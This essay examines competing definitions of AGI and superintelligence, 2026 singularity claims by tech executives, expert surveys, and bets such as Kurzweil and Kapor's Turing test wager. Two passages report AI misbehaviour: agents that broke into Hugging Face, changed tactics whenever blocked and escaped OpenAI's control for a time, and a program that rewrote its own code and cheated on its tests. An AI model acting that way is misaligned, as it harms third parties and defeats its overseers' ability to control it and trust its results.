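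*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines five levels of performance instead of a single threshold. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" the top 1%, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper rates breadth separately, so a program can be superhuman at predicting protein shapes without being general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rates the language models of the time as "emerging".

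The comparison with *skilled* adults makes a large difference. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, uses the "competent" rung as its threshold for AGI but describes it as the level of the median human. Most adults can't write a program or read Japanese, so a system could beat the median human at both and still be far worse than the median programmer or translator.

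*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, using a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from decades of testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Full marks for mathematics require only the proficiency of an educated adult, so a model that already had them would gain no points by proving the Riemann hypothesis. A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%, but it would be of limited use as an employee because it would remember nothing from one day to the next.

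Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If one system learns a new game in 50 attempts and another needs 50,000 to play equally well, a performance test gives both the same mark, but Chollet's measure rates the first much higher. He designed his ARC tests to measure this efficiency. The definition has no threshold for AGI, so people serve as the comparison.

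The most general proposal comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*. They define an agent's intelligence as its average performance on every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simple tasks:

intelligence = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the agent's expected reward on a task, from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. If there were only three tasks, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that failed the hardest task, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, would score 0.69, while an agent with rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 would score only 0.59.

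Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. That program's length also depends on the programming language, so two people using different languages could rank the same two agents differently. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the measure literally, but they take from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence are regions without sharp borders.

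They place superintelligence very high on that continuum. It has to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. They suggest that, at a minimum, it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. They limit the technology because experts with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence to solve the problem.

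The work of 10,000 people for ten years is about 200 million hours. METR's time horizon would have to double between 23 and 24 times to grow from 16 hours to that length. At one doubling every four months from March 2026, it would get there in early 2034, compared with July 2028 for a horizon of one working year. This comparison only gives an idea of how far a definition can move a date when the trend stays the same. The 2034 date is not a forecast, because METR's tasks were never meant to support such an extrapolation and 10,000 people working together differ from one person working for longer.

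The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing it, sets a lower bar because it compares AI with people and not explicitly with whole research fields. It also covers only "cognitive" tasks, so a system that could not fold laundry could still count as superintelligent. The part of LeCun's reply to Musk about robots therefore does not apply under this definition.

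### The models of late 2026

The table applies these definitions to the best models available, mainly GPT-6 Astra and the newest versions of Claude. The third column contains measurements and results, and the last column is a judgement.

| Definition | Threshold | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common argument for AGI | Better than a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks | High scores in mathematics and programming | Met |
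| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most valuable work, with high autonomy | People intervened in over half of the 4–8 hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed | Not met |
| DeepMind's "competent" AGI | As good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Many separate tests, none of which covers the whole range | Borderline, and not met if learning on the job counts |
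| DeepMind's "superhuman" level | Better than everyone across the same range | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a specialist choosing the direction | Not met, except perhaps in parts of mathematics |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | A well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 | Not met, mainly because of memory |
| Chollet | None, but people are the comparison | 62.7% or 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Near human level in small games, unclear elsewhere |
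| Legg and Hutter | None | None, because nobody can compute the score | No verdict |
| Genewein and colleagues' superintelligence | Better than tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, in virtually every domain | No direct test | Not met |
| Future of Life Institute's superintelligence | Significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Astra answered 62.5% of questions about office documents correctly on all five attempts | Not met |

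Evidence matters too. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition based on an earlier ARC test reached only 24%. Chollet's definition favoured the sceptics then. It no longer does, although the scores come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

The negative verdicts on AGI also rest on similar grounds. Models do not keep learning as an employee does, and people still have to supervise long pieces of work. Progress on both could change the verdict under several definitions within a short time and settle much of the argument over whether AGI has arrived, but the definitions of superintelligence would still differ widely.

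### Two questions about the same event

Surveys give an idea of how much wording alone can change a forecast. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

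The researchers gave much later dates for occupations:

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 | About 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, the wording of the question changed the forecast by more than five times as much as the move from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys, which drew a lot of attention as a sign that researchers had changed their minds about AI. Wording also affected the earlier part of the forecast. The researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2027, and the same chance of machines doing all occupations by 2037. For both the 10% forecast and the later one, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the wait from the survey date three and a half to four times as long.

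AI Impacts expected some effect of this kind. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked about human-level AI in three ways to reduce the noise from unknown framing biases. One was the direct question about tasks, and another came at the end of a series of questions about particular occupations. The third asked researchers how long their own subfield had taken to get this far and what fraction of the distance it had covered.

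Asking about a series of occupations first is a likely cause of the later dates. Somebody who has just thought about surgeons and lorry drivers has specific obstacles in mind, while "every task" is easy to imagine as a general rise in ability. People may also start to answer when employers would let a machine do a job, rather than when it *could* do it. Neither explanation shows which date is better. The detailed question brings more relevant considerations to mind, but recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious, which favours the earlier date. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date should also mention 2116, which came from the same survey.

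### "We are in the singularity"

The survey's designers wrote down their definitions, but Gary Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the company heads who spoke about the singularity this year had defined it. Hassabis later did, but only as "the era that we're in". The company heads' statements compare with the three classic senses as follows.

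| Speaker and date | Statement | Good: machines surpass every person and design their successors | Vinge: superhuman minds make the future unforeseeable | Kurzweil: people merge with machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, 23 March | AGI has effectively been achieved (a paraphrase) | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Demis Hassabis, May | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | Plausible as a claim about the approach | Plausible, but hard to check | Little sign of it |
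| Elon Musk, 22 July | "We are in the Singularity" | False | False, except perhaps in narrow fields | False |
| Sam Altman, 25 July | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | False | False, except perhaps in narrow fields | False |

Shivam's *AI singularity explained* lists Huang among the leaders who had used the word "singularity", but the remark it cites is about AGI. According to The Week, Huang has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Someone with a low enough threshold for AGI can consistently believe that machines have matched people and that anything beyond that is fantasy.

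Good's sense is the easiest to check. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that he didn't believe the threshold had been met and didn't think Altman believed it either. He pointed out that a month earlier Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman also distinguished a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" from an AI system updating its own code without help. ABC News presented the podcast remark as a claim that AI could now improve itself, but the words it quoted don't mention self-improvement.

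Marcus applied Good's definition more literally. He took ten tasks from an earlier bet about what an AI that matched the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current systems could do at most two. He wrote that in July, and the autumn's mathematics may have changed the count. Current systems still don't meet Good's definition, because it requires a machine to surpass everyone at *every* intellectual activity, and METR's interviews at Anthropic suggest that people still make the most important contributions to designing new models.

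Vinge's sense is harder to apply. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied to Altman that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." In Popular Science he had described the singularity as machines taking over science and engineering so that people can't keep up, and he said that even AI experts no longer knew the state of the art in their own field. By his account one symptom is already present, but a field can also become impossible to follow simply because people publish an enormous number of papers.

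The best case for a singularity in Vinge's sense came four months after Altman spoke, when Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together. One of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence was a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman. But Alpöge and Claude communicated by text, a much looser link than Vinge had in mind. They were also superhuman in only one field, and the future of most other things is about as foreseeable as it was before.

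Bostrom doubts that anyone could recognise the moment the singularity begins. He compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing any change. If that's right, neither Altman nor his critics can know whether they are already in the singularity.

James Barrat, a writer who has long warned about AI, was the only person Shivam quotes who agreed with Altman. He took the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". The incident was serious. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions by the attacking agents over several days, and the agents changed tactics whenever something blocked them. Marcus replies that a person at OpenAI started the test, that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, and that people can still turn these systems off. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group similarly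 argues in Fortune that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models pursued a task people had given them until OpenAI shut them down.

Marcus is a little too relaxed about this, since a drill is no longer just a drill once it involves breaking into another company. Barrat is right that OpenAI lost control of particular agents for a time. That supports a claim about control, which is one of the things people mean by "singularity", but it provides little evidence about superhuman intelligence.

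Kurzweil's definition leaves the least room for argument about whether the singularity has arrived. Humans have not yet merged with machines, and he predicts the singularity for 2045, 19 years after the announcements.

Altman may mean something different by "singularity" than Kurzweil does. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts Kurzweil's version, an unmistakable break, with Altman's, in which the change begins while people are still in charge and daily life seems normal. Each new ability can then count as another sign that the change has begun, which makes Altman's claim very hard to disprove. In the same week, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, traders on the betting site Polymarket saw only an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year. AGI is usually expected to come before the singularity, so Altman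 had announced the later stage while traders thought his company was unlikely to announce the earlier one.

### Superintelligence by executive order

The US government went further and renamed the whole technology. On 29 September Donald Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is titled "President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence". On the same day Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

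Trump's reason was that the new term describes the technology better. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him as saying "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest". As recently as June, his orders had used "Artificial Intelligence".

The order has a narrow legal effect. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that it binds only the executive branch, which must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as do statutes, which an executive order can't amend. The 2020 legal definition of AI still stands, and it covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. A program that recommends films would meet that definition, so a federal report may now refer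 to it as super intelligence.

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. The proposal had to address whether this definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one. Only Congress could enact the new definition.

None of this is evidence that superintelligence exists, but it does make a careless reader more likely to be misled. The term "super intelligence" appears throughout official documents from the autumn of 2026, mostly where documents from the spring had "AI". Signing the accord didn't commit the companies to a view on whether it exists, either. OpenAI's president signed, and two months later his company was still writing about superintelligence as something in the future.

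### Has AGI arrived, or can nobody define it?

The case against the concept starts from its history. About twenty years ago Legg and Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and the number has not shrunk. In 2023 some researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. Aguilera Briones notes that people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

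More evidence may not end such arguments. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested" concepts in politics, art and morality. People never stop disagreeing about these concepts because the words for them express approval as well as describe things. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" has several features of such a concept, but does not claim it has all of them. The answer also has financial consequences. The head of OpenAI has questioned whether "AGI" is a useful term, while the company raises money by promising to build it.

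This is a good argument against expecting one true definition, but it doesn't make the concept of AGI incoherent. The word "adult" is still meaningful even though countries set different ages for voting, drinking and marrying. Most of the definitions in the table are clear enough to classify a system, at least one well above or below the threshold, but they measure different things. Genewein and colleagues deliberately use coarse definitions because the gap between a median human and an organisation of experts is so large that the exact borders hardly matter for their purpose.

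People who say that AGI has already arrived have a stronger point than their critics usually admit, because no human would pass some of the tests for it. A competent lawyer is rarely also a competent programmer, radiologist and translator, so a person measured against the median skilled adult in every field would fall short in nearly all of them. We still call people generally intelligent, so it seems unfair to demand that a machine have no gaps.

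The natural reply is that people count as general because of what they can learn. The lawyer could probably have become a decent translator, and would pick up a new employer's habits within weeks. Current models start a job with far more skills than any lawyer but acquire far fewer while doing it. So the disagreement is about whether generality means the range of skills a system has or the range it can acquire. By the first definition, it is reasonable to say that AGI arrived some time ago, at least for well-specified work on a computer. AGI has not arrived by the second definition, though the high score on ARC-AGI-3 is the best sign that it might be close.

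Many decisions don't require an agreed definition. An employer choosing between a person and a model for a job needs to know how well each would do that job and how much supervision each would need. A government worried about hacking has to deal with systems that broke into another company, even though they don't meet most of the definitions of AGI in the table.

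## Why are the claims hard to test, and what would make them testable?

People who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether it applies. Van Rooyen reports in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) that, after Altman's announcement in July, two South African experts accepted the same test but reached different conclusions. Most public claims about the singularity come with no test, or with one that only an AI company could carry out.

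### What gets in the way

The simplest obstacle to testing these claims is that they lack a threshold. Altman has made much the same announcement twice. In June 2025 he wrote "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", according to The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon*, and thirteen months later he said that we were in the singularity. AI systems improved enormously in between, so if one description fits the models of both dates, it can't depend much on what the models can do. Fortune (2025) allowed that his first announcement might be right, in an article about an AI program that changed its own code and sometimes cheated on its tests. Because Altman had named no threshold, nobody could say whether such a program was enough to show that the takeoff had started.

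A forecast with a date is easy to test, but a missed date doesn't refute the general claim that superintelligence is close, because the forecaster can name a later year. For example, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives one reason why people keep making such forecasts. The future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat from any point on an exponential curve. People in any year can therefore feel that they are at the turning point, but the feeling is no evidence that they are.

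A third difficulty arises when someone chooses the threshold after the event. When Musk announced the singularity in July, he pointed to recent incidents in which AI had hacked outside systems and solved open mathematical problems. Suppose 20 possible events would each look like a sign of the singularity, and each has an independent 10% chance of happening in an ordinary year of AI progress. At least one would then happen in about 88% of ordinary years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence in this respect, because people had named it in advance.

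Many forecasts also depend on a condition. In August, the AI Futures Project assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. If the Automated Coder is late, the forecasters could say that the condition failed, so their forecast never applied. They could avoid this by extending the deadline by the length of any pause, so that a two-week pause would excuse a delay of about two weeks but not two years. They could also publish a second probability that allows for pauses, which people need for real-world planning anyway.

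Other claims depend on evidence that only companies hold. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled rests partly on redacted data, so an outsider who doubts it can't show where it is wrong. Only a company could test whether it has a superhuman AI researcher, and no company is likely to take AI away from its best people just to make the comparison. The people best placed to guess the result work for the company, which may not want to publish their guess.

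Some writers also think people could enter the singularity without noticing. Vinge expected the triggering event to come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". Bostrom compared this to falling into a black hole, and The Week quotes him saying the traveller is "henceforth forever separated from the rest of the universe".

Altman's claim could become testable if someone worked out where the technological singularity's horizon lies, as physicists have for black holes. An astronaut would feel nothing special at the horizon of a very large black hole, but she could work out when she crossed it from the black hole's mass and her own position. For a black hole that doesn't spin, the horizon is about 3 kilometres from the centre for every solar mass. Nobody has a comparable theory for the technological singularity, and until somebody does, a normal daily life is evidence neither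 for nor against Altman's claim. Seth thinks people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight, which would delay a test but not prevent one.

### Are the claims unscientific?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. By this standard, "The singularity will come one day" and Hassabis's definition of the singularity as "the era that we're in" are both unscientific, because neither rules out anything by any date.

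But people have used ordinary data to test some claims about a singularity or the developments leading to one. Von Foerster and colleagues' formula predicted far more than the 8.3 billion people alive at the start of 2026, so it failed. Volunteers have graded Kurzweil's many dated predictions. The criticism that such claims are untestable therefore applies to particular statements, not the whole subject, and a speaker can often answer it by adding a date and a criterion.

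A dated forecast can be tested even if its key term is vague, as long as the outcome isn't a borderline case. Nobody can name the minute at which day becomes night, but a forecast of darkness by noon would still be wrong. Similarly, a pocket calculator is not superintelligent, and a system that beat large teams of experts in every field would be. Vagueness is a bigger problem for claims about AGI in 2026, because current models are borderline cases under several definitions of AGI. They are still well short of most definitions of superintelligence.

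Evidence can also favour a hypothesis that has no sharp boundary. A doctor becomes more confident that a patient is recovering as the fever falls, although no exact temperature marks recovery. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. Such a rise is more likely if superintelligence is a few years away than if it is a century away, so it should raise the estimated chance of an early date, even among people who disagree about where superintelligence begins. They can reasonably disagree about how much, and someone who thinks companies would have mastered such tests whether superintelligence was near or far should hardly change their estimate.

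Sceptics move their thresholds too. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* revisits an interview in which Kurzweil complained that whenever researchers mastered an area of AI, people stopped counting it as AI. His example was machine vision, then already a $300 million business. Seth similarly says the Turing test has been a moving benchmark because "what it takes to convince us changes".

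It can be reasonable to move a threshold after a machine reaches it. Before computers mastered chess, people had good reason to think that playing it well required general intelligence, and the computers' success showed that it didn't. A sceptic who decides that a test was too easy should admit that the machine passed, explain what the test failed to measure, and name a harder one before the next result arrives. The same rule should apply to people who announce singularities.

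### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor named a test 27 years before its deadline. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. According to Wired, the foundation's founders wanted to make people accountable for their predictions, because people tend to remember only the few that come true.

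Alan Turing had left open how long the conversation should last and who should judge it. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) fills in these details:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, choose a third member, and the three form a committee.
2. The committee picks three judges and three people to compete against the computer.
3. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
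4. Each judge labels every candidate as human or machine, then ranks the four from least to most human.
5. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human, and if its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the people.

The candidates may invent their life stories, because otherwise a judge could identify the computer by asking where it went to school. The rules also define a human as a person whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even from outside the body. This prevents the humans Kurzweil expects to merge with machines from serving as judges. Read literally, it might also exclude many people who rely on AI in 2029.

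The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass, and this gap could decide the result. If the computer imitated a human perfectly, each judge could only guess which candidate was the machine. Assuming each judge ranks the candidates at random, with the supposed machine last, counting the possible rankings shows that the computer would pass a single trial about 56% of the time.

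| Trials it must pass, out of three | Chance that a perfect imitator succeeds |
|---|---|
| At least one | 92% |
| At least two | 59% |
| All three | 18% |

The committee is supposed to write the detailed procedures, and it should settle this point before anyone knows which answer would help whom.

### Why the 2025 study doesn't settle it

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time.

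That result depended on a prompt telling GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. With a prompt that only told it that it was in a Turing test, the figure fell to 36%, as Dolan reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026). ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

| | The study | The bet |
|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | 5 minutes, shared between the two candidates; 15 in a follow-up | 2 hours with each candidate |
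| Judges | Students and online participants | Three people the committee chooses |
| Candidates | One program and one person | One computer and three people |
| To pass | Judges pick the program as the human at least as often as they pick the person | Two of three judges take it for a human, and it ranks high enough |

Kurzweil therefore can't claim the money on the strength of this study, but it is some evidence about his chances. Judges picked LLaMa, a model from Meta, as the human 56% of the time in both the five-minute and fifteen-minute versions, so tripling the time gave them no visible advantage against it. GPT-5 reached 59% in the longer version. But the bet's two hours are eight times as long as that, and most of the judges made small talk. Experts who know where language models usually fail might do better, and Dolan mentions expert judges as a subject for future research.

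Kurzweil had expected such disputes. In his 2005 book, quoted in *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed*, he predicted a period of premature claims that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk. In 2014 he rejected a claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, although accepting it would have helped him win. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he published his own conversation with the bot. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old writing in a second language, which gave judges an excuse for its mistakes. The young persona in the 2025 study may have similarly lowered expectations.

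The study also weakens the reasons both men gave. Kapor argued that most human knowledge comes from experience and is never written down, so a machine couldn't acquire it by reading. But models trained mostly on text have now passed as people for at least 15 minutes. Kurzweil argued that a machine without fully human intelligence couldn't use tricks to pass a properly designed test. But judges tended to think candidates were human if they made typing errors or didn't know things, and Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Seth calls it a test of "human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". The bet could have a clear winner in 2029 and still leave people arguing about whether a computer that passed is intelligent.

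CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a proposal in *Science* that researchers stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. This makes sense for superintelligence, because a machine far above human level would have to hide most of its abilities to pass as a person.

Neither man appears to have conceded, and the foundation doesn't appear to have declared a winner. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In July 2025, the prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* on Manifold gave him 60%. Part of the gap may come from the market's rules, because it pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he won. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* complains that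 the foundation's betting site never caught on and was effectively unusable for several years, and suggests winding it down. Someone could therefore expect a computer to pass and still doubt that anyone will hold the test properly. The rules let Kurzweil call a session before 2029 if he pays for it or raises the money.

### Writing better criteria

Metaculus (2022) also collects forecasts of when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The 2025 study fell short on all three counts, since it used short conversations and ordinary people who mostly chatted. In October 2025 the median forecast was May 2029, which implies only a little more than an even chance by the end of that year, against 85% for Kurzweil's bet. The forecasts may differ because different people answered (525 forecast the bet and 175 the other question), or because they expected the bet's judges to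 be easier to fool.

Metaculus's question about the first general AI system requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and reach set scores on exam questions and programming problems. A checklist like this makes it fairly clear whether a system qualifies, but the date depends on whichever requirement is met last. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would fail if it couldn't assemble the car. A system might also meet every requirement and still be unable to learn a new job.

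Such a list is harder to write for superintelligence, because it would have to include problems that no person can solve but whose answers people can still judge. Mathematics is convenient because a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. In other fields, forecasters could name problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as predicting the results of experiments before anyone runs them. They would also need to say how many fields make up "virtually all domains", because without that number a forecast has no real threshold.

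Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe how Marcus tried to get Musk to accept specific milestones by offering him a bet on AGI. Vivek Wadhwa and others raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk didn't answer. One task was to take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can verify, which AI systems have since come much closer to doing. Another was to write code without gluing together code from existing libraries. The tasks on Marcus's later list with the researcher Miles Brundage vary more in how easily they can be judged. Checking a legal brief for invented cases is simple, but film critics might never agree on whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar.

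Clear milestones can also be poorly chosen. A commenter in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* had bet on slow progress and expected to lose. He blamed his forecasts, which had put advanced AI too far in the future, but also admitted that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. Extending existing trends would have shown that he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot.

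### A bet on economic growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a good model of how to write the rules. In August the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, measured a year or more earlier.

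The two sides anticipated several disputes:

- They named the exact government series.
- Growth counts only from the previous peak. If output fell from 100 to 80 and recovered to 96, it would have grown by 20%, but it would still be below its peak and MacAskill would not win.
- Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.
- If the first figures show growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides wait for the third official estimate. Later revisions can't reopen the bet.
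- A neutral arbiter decides if the government abandons the series.

The stakes imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, but none of the bettors has to believe that number. If MacAskill thought the chance was 30%, he would expect to gain $5,000 on average from risking $10,000 to win $40,000. If Moll thought it was 10%, he would expect to gain the same amount from the other side. The bet shows only that they disagree about whether the chance is above or below 20%.

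The bet also tests less than its title suggests. The rules count growth from any cause, not only from AI. Superintelligence could arrive in 2032 and leave output per person almost unchanged by the deadline, since new abilities take time to reach the economy. Nobody has set the money aside, so payment depends on each bettor's reputation. People who expect superintelligence to cause a catastrophe also have little reason to want the winnings, so the bet is a poor way to find out what they believe.

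People who don't want to bet can still publish a forecast for others to grade. By September, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the eleven forecasts it follows, and only the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which may be less accurate than average. It also counts a near miss the same as a distant one. For example, one of the four failures was Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, although by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code.

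Governments and companies could publish similar indicators, such as the research measurements that Cunningham and colleagues list. An indicator can test the claim only if someone states beforehand which values would count for an explosion and which would count against it. Otherwise, people on both sides can wait for the figure and then explain it to fit their views.

### What a quiet year can show

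Even a perfectly written forecast may teach people very little at first. Suppose Ana gives superintelligence a one-third chance of arriving within a year, as Christiano did on his no-slowdown condition, and Leo gives it 3%. The year passes and nothing happens. Ana had given that outcome a probability of 2/3 and Leo 0.97, so the odds in favour of Ana's view change by a factor of

(2/3)/0.97 ≈ 0.69

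If superintelligence does arrive, the factor is

(1/3)/0.03 ≈ 11

Someone who trusted both forecasters equally at the start would be 92% confident in Ana after the event, but still 41% confident in her after a quiet year. If both repeated their forecasts every year, it would take about six quiet years for that confidence to fall to about 10%. Ana could be badly wrong for most of that time without losing many listeners. If she is right, strong evidence will come only when the event happens, and by then it may be too late to prepare.

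Predictions about intermediate events can separate the two views much faster. Suppose Ana and Leo also forecast whether, within six months, AI agents will choose and complete research projects that experts accept in a public test. Ana gives this an 80% chance and Leo gives it 30%. A failure would multiply the odds in favour of Ana's view by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Two independent failures of this kind would count against her view slightly more than six quiet years would. Two independent successes would multiply the odds by about seven.

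This works only if the forecasters disagree about the interim event. If both gave it an 80% chance, even an impressive result would not favor one forecaster over the other. Erdil's predictions about video games and household robots by the end of 2027 can provide such a test only if people who expect superintelligence sooner publish their own probabilities for the same two events.
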